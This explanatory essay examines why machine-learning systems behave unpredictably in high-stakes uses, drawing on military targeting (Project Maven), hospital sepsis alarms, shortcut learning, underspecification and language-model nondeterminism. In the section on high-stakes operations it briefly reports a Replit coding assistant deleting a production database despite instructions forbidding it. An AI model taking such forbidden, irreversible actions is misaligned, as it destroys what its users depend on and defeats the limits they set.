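# Why machine-learning systems are hard to predict in high-stakes operations: data curation, technical debt and human-machine teams

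## What does it mean for a machine-learning system to be predictable?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer extracts a rule from examples instead of a person writing it. The UK government, in its defence AI strategy, describes it as finding patterns in sample data and applying them to new data. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, carmakers use them to steer, network defenders use them to detect intrusions, and companies sell them to armies for identifying targets and planning resupply. A system that is sometimes wrong can still be useful in these jobs if people can predict when it will be wrong, but the errors of learned systems are often hard to predict.

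### From written rules to learned ones

A programmer could write a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a rule that sounds the alarm when temperature and heart rate both pass certain limits. Anyone who can read the rule can work out what the alarm will do for any patient. Machine-learning developers start instead with training data, in this case the records of past patients, each labeled with whether sepsis followed. A training procedure runs through the records many times, adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, to bring the output closer to the labels. The final parameters and the formula that combines them are the model. The developers then measure how often the model is right on test data, which are records they kept out of the training. If they are satisfied with the score, they deploy the model, which means using it on new patients.

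A machine-learning model applies a rule that nobody wrote and that usually nobody can read from its parameters. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes the consequences for testing: small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, there is typically no formal theory to guarantee behaviour, and testers cannot try every condition. Testers cannot try every condition in much ordinary software either. The number of possible grey images of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits, so testers of any image program can only sample. But an engineer can read the code of a written program and reason about whole classes of untested inputs, which is mostly not possible with a large learned model. A test score is good evidence about inputs that resemble the test data and much weaker evidence about the rest.

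A system can be hard to predict without being random. Many trained models are entirely deterministic and give the same image the same label every time, but they are hard to predict because nobody knows the rule they follow. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually do involve chance, because the software draws each word from a range of likely ones. Agents are language models that act through other software. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that, because of this randomness, users cannot tell whether running a task again will produce the same outcome, or even cost the same.

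The model is also only one part of what a hospital installs. Other software collects the measurements, converts them, feeds them to the model, compares the output with a threshold and shows the result to a nurse or passes it to another program. If a new thermometer starts reporting in Fahrenheit, a sound model will produce nonsense. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, likewise want governments to assess weapons as "systems of systems", including sensors, actuators and control interfaces, because hidden interactions among the parts can create unintended feedback loops. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) that AI differs from traditional software partly because training data may change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly". Predicting what the sepsis alarm will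 do next winter therefore requires predicting how the data and the surrounding software will change, and how the parts will interact.

### What will the system do?

In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) call a system predictable to the extent that people can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their definition covers correct outputs as well as errors. They argue that even if the designers made no mistakes, a system in use may still produce formally correct outcomes that nobody wants and that nobody could have foreseen at the time of deployment.

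Suppose a network-defence model is designed to isolate any machine that behaves unlike its neighbours. During an emergency, a hospital's backup server starts sending out far more data than usual, and the model cuts it off. The server was behaving unlike its neighbours, so a count of the model's errors would not include the incident, even though the hospital lost its backup when it needed it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies this idea to language models in military decision-making, which are hard to anticipate "even when they are functioning as designed".

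Two years before Taddeo and colleagues, UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, published a study of the same problem in weapons. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of that study, described "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) addressed this by separating a technical sense from an operational one. In the technical sense, a system is predictable if it performs in use as it did in testing. In the operational sense, it is predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions in a given situation. A system can be predictable in the technical sense but not the operational one. For example, a drone that searches a valley and picks its own way around obstacles may fly as well as it did in trials, while its operator cannot anticipate which way it will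 turn behind the next ridge because the operator does not know what is there.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), distinguishes two senses of predictability. The narrow sense means knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and the broad sense means knowing the outcome. Every autonomous system is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense because its surroundings trigger its actions. Machine learning also obscures the process, which makes a system less predictable in the narrow sense.

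Spazian and colleagues call predictability neither static nor universally measurable, because it depends on the system's surroundings and on how well the people involved understand the system. As the ICRC notes, an operator can make the consequences more predictable without changing the model, by limiting the task, the area and the time of operation. The drone, for example, is much easier to predict when it flies over one flat field for five minutes.

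In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues think it is hopeless to predict every action of a self-driving car, and unnecessary, because a passenger needs to know only whether the car will arrive safely. They therefore define predictability over "validity", meaning whatever measure of success and safety the people concerned care about. This is sensible, but it can leave out details that matter. One of their examples is a program that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments and always picks a wrong one. By their measure it is perfectly predictable, since everyone knows in advance that it will fail, even though nobody knows which of the four wrong departments will get the complaint. That hardly matters for complaints, but when a system misidentifies a bus, it matters a great deal whether it reports a lorry or a missile launcher. The framework can account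 for this difference, because validity may include costs as well as correctness, but only if somebody thinks of those costs beforehand.

### Two classifiers, each right 90% of the time

Accuracy, the measure developers most often report, is the share of outputs that are right. Two image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture, could have the same accuracy but make different errors. For example, each might get 900 of the same 1,000 images right, where 900 were taken by day and 100 at night. The first gets every daytime image right and every night image wrong. The second makes 100 errors with no pattern, so about 90 are on daytime images and 10 on night images. An operator who knows that the first classifier fails at night can have people look at the night images instead.

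| Classifier | Errors by day | Errors by night | Errors left when people take over at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only at night | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fails at random | 90 | 10 | 90 |

With the first classifier, checking a tenth of the images removes every error, assuming that the people are right. With the second, the same effort leaves 90 errors among the other 900 images, so the error rate is still 10%. No other choice of 100 images would be expected to do better, and to catch every error the operator must check every image, so the classifier saves no work. The operator can estimate roughly how many errors the second classifier will make in a day, which helps in planning for the damage but not in deciding whether a particular image is classified correctly. Rabanser and colleagues point out the same problem in current tests of AI agents, where accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent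 that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails randomly at the same rate.

The first classifier has an advantage only for people who have found the pattern. If both are used for a job where half the images were taken at night, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 50% while the second's stays at 90%. An operator who had seen only the two equal scores would be worse off with the "predictable" one. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives a military example. If testing shows that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look out for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people in a way that testing never revealed, they have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting.

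Most real systems presumably lie somewhere between these two classifiers. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the range with six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, so a passenger could predict either system's failures from a single fact. Predicting the next two requires both facts. The last two follow no simple rule based on road or weather, and perhaps no rule at all. Whether a failure counts as random therefore depends partly on what the person predicting it can observe and how complicated a rule they can use. A developer may make a seemingly random failure predictable by finding the condition behind it, but sometimes no such condition exists. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, use the example of a fair coin, where many flips will confirm that heads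 comes up half the time but won't help anyone predict the next flip.

### Reliability and explainability

Predictability differs from reliability. NIST takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, under which a reliable item does what its users require, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. According to the ICRC, reliability measures how often a system fails, while predictability concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is unreliable but predictable. Usage is not settled, however. Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one of four parts of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety, and use it more narrowly to mean whether the system's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. That confidence is one possible way to foresee a failure,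 but it would be little help to an operator whose system reports high confidence in wrong answers at night.

Explainability concerns how a system arrived at its output. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, describes the aim as a clear account of how the system works that doesn't include every calculation. Explainability and predictability can each exist without the other. Zhou and colleagues observe that a passenger may trust a self-driving car without understanding its software, because the passenger can judge from the weather and the road whether it will cope. An accident investigator may fully explain a crash that nobody could have predicted.

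Explanations of large models are also often approximations. One common technique fits a simpler model to the large model's outputs and derives the explanation from the simpler model. Marijan warns that this may capture only a snapshot of what happens inside the original, and cites scholars who call the result "ersatz understanding". Explanations can still help with prediction. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* notes that opacity makes failures harder to diagnose. A team that has diagnosed one failure is more likely to foresee similar ones.

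### What makes an operation high-stakes

If a music service recommends a dull song, the listener can skip it, so nobody needs to predict the mistake. Prediction starts to matter when trial and error can have serious consequences, most obviously severe harm. The ICRC calls a task safety-critical when it involves a risk of death, injury or damage to property.

The need for predictability depends on how much time people have to react, as well as on how severe the consequences could be. A program that suggests diagnoses from scans can affect whether a patient lives or dies, but if a doctor has a week to look again, the hospital can correct an unexpected result after it occurs. A person supervising an autonomous system needs to understand the situation, have a way to step in and have, in the ICRC's words, "enough time to intervene". When there is too little time to react, the only protection left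 is to have known beforehand what the system would do. The commanders Probasco and colleagues discuss work under this time pressure, with incomplete information that keeps changing.

Some actions cannot be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. An accuracy score would give that the same weight as a badly formatted reply. They keep safety out of their overall reliability average because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still score well. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) gives AI-enabled weapons the highest risk rating on both safety and non-determinism (the same situation leading to different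 behaviour).

### Data, shortcuts and people

Much of what makes a learned system surprising comes from outside the model. Data curation is the work of collecting, selecting, labelling, cleaning, updating and documenting the data used to train and test a system, and the data it consults in use. It affects predictability because a model can learn only the patterns in its data, and a gap in the data goes unnoticed until a case that falls within it turns up. Probasco and colleagues mention a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. Trained on Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany, where the landscape looks very different. A record of where the images came from would give a German user some warning, which a test score alone would not. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, expects that data problems will inevitably cause failures in autonomous systems, but that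 the individual failures will be impossible to anticipate.

Technical debt is the future work and risk that a team takes on by using shortcuts to build or change a system. Suppose an engineer in a hurry copies the sepsis model's score into a second program, which assigns beds, and tells nobody. A year later the model's developers change the scale of the score, and patients start going to the wrong wards. The developers could have foreseen this only if they had known about the connection. Such shortcuts make a system less predictable even when the model at its centre is simple and good.

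A human-machine team is one or more people and a machine that share a task and depend on each other's actions. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) uses the partnership between people and working animals as a starting point for thinking about such teams, and describes people as working together with these systems rather than as users. This distinction matters for prediction because the outcome depends on how people respond as well as on what the model does. For example, a nurse who has heard forty false alarms in a week may ignore the next one, which changes the patient's treatment even though the model is the same.

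The nurse, in turn, has to predict the alarm. The survey *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) reports research in which Johnson traces good teamwork between people and machines to three conditions: each can see what the other is doing or planning, has a model of the other good enough to predict its behaviour, and can redirect it. Johnson also found that more autonomous systems required more attention to collaboration.

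## Why do systems that pass their tests behave differently in use?

A nurse trying to predict how a new sepsis alarm will behave can start with its test results, but a good score may be a less reliable guide than she expects. Her patients may differ from those in the test records. The model may have scored well by relying on a clue that is missing at the bedside, or the test may have been too easy to distinguish a sound model from an unsound one. If the system contains a language model, it may also answer the same question differently at different times.

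### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run a system on 3,000 cases and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 5%, and for any higher rate it is smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

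This works only if the tests are independent, and often they aren't. If the 3,000 cases are video frames from thirty drone flights, the frames from one flight share light, weather and landscape, and a system that handles one frame will probably handle the next. In the worst case, the 3,000 frames count as only thirty tests, and the limit rises to about 10%.

The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. Say that 5% of the cases in the field are of a kind that nobody tested, and that the system fails on 40% of them. Even if it fails on only 1 in 1,000 of the familiar cases, its overall failure rate is

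0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02095,

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the limit the testers calculated. Nearly all of it comes from the untested kind, so another 30,000 tests on familiar cases would not help. Ten tests on the untested kind would have had a better than 99% chance of turning up at least one failure. The hard part is knowing that the kind exists.

Developers can work through the conditions they know about, but they can't list conditions that nobody has thought of. The self-driving car company Waymo had already validated its system for rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures when it set out its plans for winter driving in *Creating an All-Weather Driver* (2025). It treated snow as a separate problem, which it divided into light dustings, whiteouts, icy patches and roadside snowbanks.

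### Changed inputs: Maven outside the desert

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. It causes errors because training penalises wrong answers only on the inputs it includes. A model trained on desert footage learns to separate trucks from sand. Its response to a truck under trees depends on parameters fitted to the desert, so it may be right or wrong. An ordinary classifier will still produce a label, because it can only choose from a fixed list.

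Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, repeatedly had this problem. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, described the failures in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. Much of the early training footage came from the Middle East. Once the algorithms worked well enough in the desert, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks, tell when a tank had lost its turret, or pick out objects in snow.

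The best-known figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure object recognition, not the performance of the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the project. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes that platform from the wider programme. Accounts of the recognition task also differ. A report on Nordot says the task was to identify a tank, and that the lowest score was for snow.

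Maven's overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of images. If a quarter of the images showed bad conditions and Maven got 30% of those right, it must have got 70% of the others right to average 60%. An analyst should then expect 30% accuracy during a week of blizzards and 70% under clear skies, rather than the published 60%.

Retraining restored much of the performance that Maven had lost in Ukraine. According to Manson, the Maven team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she describes suppliers retraining models overnight. Detection scores that had dropped to between 10% and 30% began to recover. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts that by May 2022 the US Army's 18th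 Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, and that it passed on 267 on its busiest day. Distribution shift of this sort can be temporary, but correcting it requires data from the new place. An army has the least of that data in the first days of a war, when it may need the system most.

The 2024 figures are probably too low for Maven's best models today. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image work in 2023, states in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models' accuracy has improved to "meet or exceed human" performance. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) goes further and calls the technology mature, with slow adoption as the remaining problem. But NGA gives no figures, and models could match humans in clear weather over a familiar country and still have every problem seen in Ukraine. Manson reports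 that ship recognition is still well short of what the military wants, despite an enormous collection of images, and that a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with one camera.

NGA seems to have drawn a similar lesson about local conditions. Frank Whitworth, then its director, said in GovCIO's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that Maven uses many models because developers can tailor them to different situations. Tailored models should lose less accuracy to distribution shift if someone chooses the right one and notices when the situation changes. The agency has also written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models under them, one from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*.

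### Changed frequencies and labels: the Epic sepsis model

A system can also become less useful even when every individual input looks familiar. Take a sepsis alarm that goes off for 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without it. In a hospital where 70 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 42 correct alerts and 93 false ones, so 31% of alerts are correct. In a hospital where 20 of every 1,000 have sepsis, it raises 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 11% are correct. The alarm works the same way in both hospitals, but a nurse who moves from the first to the second will find its alerts much less trustworthy.

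The labels may change their meaning too. If developers train a model on records in which "sepsis" means that the hospital billed for sepsis, the model learns to predict the bill. Doctors will read its output as a prediction of the disease. The patients and measurements may be the same in both cases, but the right answers are different. (Plain errors in the labels are another matter, and belong with data curation.)

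Both problems bear on the most closely studied case in medicine, a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), but only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

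Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Michigan result was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

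The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies of the original model, with a combined cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65. Individual results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

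Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The original applied the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the new one trains on local records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently in the background. The improvement suggests that training on local records helps, but the study cannot show how much local training contributed, because Epic changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis at the same time and all four systems had tuned the model to their own patients.

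The new version still behaves differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A patient with a score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct, depending on the site. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, so it could help cause its own prediction to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the change, so this effect was probably small. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

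### Shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. Training reinforces any cue that improves the predictions, whatever the reason it works. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study of a model for diagnosing skin lesions. Doctors had used surgical ink to mark the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, and the model relied strongly on the ink.

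Better training on those images makes this weakness worse by teaching the model to rely more on the ink that doctors drew on the skin. The doctors may have known things that the picture does not show, such as how the lesion felt or how quickly it had grown, and the ink reflects their conclusion. A model that ignores the ink therefore loses useful information and scores lower on test images from the same clinics. But when a doctor uses the model to decide whether a lesion is suspicious in the first place, nobody has drawn on the skin yet, so the model that scored higher by using the ink performs worse.

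The original Epic model may have had a similar flaw. It used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor performance. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a score that rises after the prescription will look accurate in the records without giving the doctor new information. This would fit the Michigan study's finding that, of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

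Models learn other shortcuts from an institution's routines. Hospitals diagnose acute kidney injury from a blood test, which most patients have in the morning as part of a standard panel. Staff order extra tests at other hours for patients they are worried about. A model can therefore learn something about a patient's risk from the time of the test, apart from its result. This shortcut stops working when the hospital changes its rounds or night staffing, and the people planning those changes would not expect them to affect a kidney-injury alert.

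### Many models, one score

With the ink marks, the training data favour the wrong model. D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, were more interested in what they call underspecification, where many different models, good and bad, pass the same tests equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Earlier researchers had noticed that a learning problem can have many near-optimal solutions. D'Amour and colleagues showed how much this matters in working systems.

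In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days, so early on the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D. Data from the first weeks are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. If the growth rate is 0.3 per day, people might be infecting 1.3 others per day for one day (1.3 − 1 = 0.3) or 0.35 others per day for twenty days (0.35 − 0.05 = 0.3). Both explanations fit the early data equally well, but in a city of a million people, the standard equations predict a peak of about 29,000 simultaneous infections under the first and about 579,000 under the second. A computer fitting the model to the early data will return one of these answers, or something in between, depending on where its search began.

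Large models, with millions of parameters, have the same problem. To measure it, D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a model with the same design, data and procedure. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the parameters' starting values. They confirmed that the copies scored almost equally on ordinary test data, then gave them stress tests, which are inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. A flaw determined by the training data should appear to the same degree in every copy, so differences between copies would mean that the data had not determined the behaviour.

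For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used model. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies and, in brackets, the standard deviation between them in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
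| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies differed in accuracy more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on pixelated ones. But average accuracy fell from 76% to 20%, which is far more than the copies differed from each other. Most of the loss was therefore common to every copy and came from distribution shift. Underspecification explains why some copies kept more accuracy than others.

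Models with equal accuracy can also disagree about individual cases. On the objects in varied settings, two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Some increase is unavoidable, because models that are usually wrong can be wrong in many ways. But an operator's experience with one copy would be a poor guide to how another will label a particular object.

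The medical results are more modest. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina performed alike on the camera types in their training data but varied more on a new type. The predicted risks from two of the copies matched actual outcomes about equally well on the old cameras, but one copy's matched much better than the other's on the new camera. The evidence is weak for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy seemed to vary unusually from copy to copy for one of the four skin types tested, but with four comparisons, a result that striking would turn up by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call this part exploratory.

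Copies of the same model can learn different shortcuts, and the clearest demonstration comes from language. Researchers trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch, then adapted each version 20 times for each of several tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such sentences tend to share words, so a model can score well by counting the overlap, but it will then conclude that "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test, but their scores varied much more on stress tests that penalise such shortcuts. In another task, the models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from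 0.26 to 0.51.

Simple models can also perform differently outside their tests. The team built 1,000 linear formulas for predicting eye pressure from genes, each using different stand-ins for groups of closely related genetic variants. The formulas did about equally well on British participants in a large health database. On participants whom the researchers classed as non-British, some formulas did much better than others, and a formula's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (the correlation was 0.135).

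Because the copies differ, some behave better than others with no loss of ordinary accuracy, and a developer who knows which behaviour to test can use a stress test to pick one of those. But the result applies only to the copy tested, so a hospital that retrains the same model with a new seed should test it again.

### Do larger models solve the problem?

Larger models trained on more varied data should suffer less from distribution shift because fewer inputs are new to them. The table supports this. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every kind of image, and its advantage was greatest on some of the badly corrupted ones. Predictions also differed less often between copies of BiT than between copies of ResNet-50.

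The evidence on underspecification is mixed. BiT's copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more than twice as much on images with altered contrast. The comparison probably makes BiT look more consistent than it is, since all 30 copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the last stage of training. D'Amour and colleagues suspected that as models grow, underspecification might account for a larger share of the errors that remain. Their experiments date from 2020, and both image models are small by current standards. The language model in the next experiment has roughly 700 times as many parameters as BERT. The 2020 results are therefore not estimates for today's systems, but making models bigger does not remove the cause D'Amour and colleagues identified, which is a test that cannot distinguish between different models.

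### The same question, a different answer

Large language models add a source of variation unrelated to training. Users who want repeatable output can set the "temperature" to zero, which turns off the random choice of words. The software then always picks the token (a word or part of a word) that the model scores highest, so the same question should produce the same answer every time, but in practice the answers often differ.

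Computers round most of the numbers in a model because they store them in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A computer that kept only three digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first and then added 8 to 1,000, it would round the result to 1,010. The order of the additions therefore changes the total. Real systems keep more digits, but they perform enormous numbers of additions, and a tiny difference can decide which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first.

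*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that many engineers were mostly wrong to blame a language model's varying outputs on the order in which a chip's processing cores finish their shares of a calculation. Adding up the shares in whatever order they finish can change the result, but the calculations that produce a model's output generally avoid that kind of addition. When the company multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

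The variation comes from other people's requests. A server saves time by processing several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the software divides up the additions. The same request may therefore have its numbers added in a different order at a busy moment than at a quiet one. The server would produce exactly the same results if it received the same set of requests, but a user sees only their own request and can't tell how many others there are.

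Thinking Machines Lab tested this on the open model Qwen3-235B. With the temperature at zero, it asked the model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This difference was harmless because both are true, but each new token depends on the ones before it, so answers that differ slightly at first can differ more as they continue. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found the problem especially severe in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. A rounding difference in an early token can lead these models to reason differently and can affect whether the final answer is correct.

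A single test run at temperature zero may therefore show only one of several possible answers. That answer may also be unrepresentative if the test server is quiet and the system later runs on a busy one. An emergency could plausibly bring both the heaviest traffic and the most important questions.

The company also showed how to remove the variation, by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely available program for running language models, adopted the method. An organisation that can accept slower answers can therefore have repeatable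 ones, as long as it keeps the same number and type of chips, since changing either can alter the output. Repeatability makes a failure much easier to reproduce and investigate, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a small change in the wording of the question may still produce a different one.

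## How do choices about data produce unexpected behaviour?

Sensible decisions put surgical ink in the skin photographs and billing codes behind the first Epic sepsis model. Neither decision looked like a choice about what software would do years later. Data curation consists largely of such decisions, and the people who make them rarely see the results.

### Data cascades

A data cascade is a chain of later failures that starts from an early, unnoticed problem in the data. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google Research introduced the term in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). They interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for uses where mistakes can hurt someone. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on East and West Africa. The most common fields were health, with 19 people, and food and farming, with ten. Of the 53, 92%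 described at least one cascade, and 45.3% described two or more in a single project. The team identified four main triggers.

| Trigger | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world differs from the training data or changes | 54.7% | Weather shifts a roadside camera, and the system stops detecting traffic violations |
| Developers lack knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model predicts the wrong poaching sites because most past attacks are missing from its data |
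| The people collecting the data have other priorities | 32.1% | Field staff leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Organisations do not document what they pass on | 20.8% | Collaborators change a dataset's format, and a team loses four months of medical robotics data |

These percentages are self-reported, and the researchers recruited many interviewees through professional networks and referrals. The definition of a cascade also covers both wasted weeks and harm to patients. The figures are good evidence that developers in these fields routinely run into cascades, but they don't show what share of working systems has a serious one.

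Cascades stayed hidden mainly because developers had no measure of data quality and used the model's accuracy on test data instead. If every record in a collection has the same fault, the test records have it too, and the score stays high. The slowest cascades took two or three years to appear, almost always after deployment. Incentives made this worse, since publications and jobs go to people who build new models, and clients were reluctant to pay for careful data collection.

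### A reasonable choice at each stage

CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a study of data in military AI, lists eleven processes that data can go through, from collection to deletion. Developers or their partners make choices in most of these processes.

Data collection often falls to people with more urgent work to do. Stumborg (2019), in *See You in a Month*, describes American patrols that disarmed roadside bombs and had to move on before anyone could record the details. A technician had to write the report before going to bed, after a twelve-hour patrol in hundred-degree heat. An analyst who trains a model on such reports years later cannot tell which entries the technician remembered and which he guessed. Paying collectors more does not always help. Sambasivan and colleagues heard of field workers who made up data when they had little incentive to gather it, and of others whom high payments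 led to collect too much of one kind.

Developers tend to select clean training examples because models learn more easily from them. One team trained a model to detect eye disease on images free of visual noise, and the model failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them. Another team trained a model on satellite pictures of the north-eastern United States because it had those pictures, and the model did not work where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. In both cases, the developers' choice of data created distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data in use, before the system was deployed.

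Labels taken from past decisions can record mistakes as correct answers. A developer of insurance software in India used past decisions on claims as labels, and estimated that 10–15% of those decisions were wrong. A model trained on them learns to repeat some of the mistakes, and a test based on the same records marks each repeated mistake as correct.

Filtering can change which cases a dataset represents. A developer working on criminal justice in India had to throw out records with missing details, such as the time of year they were collected. If the busiest courts are the ones that leave out dates, the filtered data will contain few of their cases, and the model will be least reliable there.

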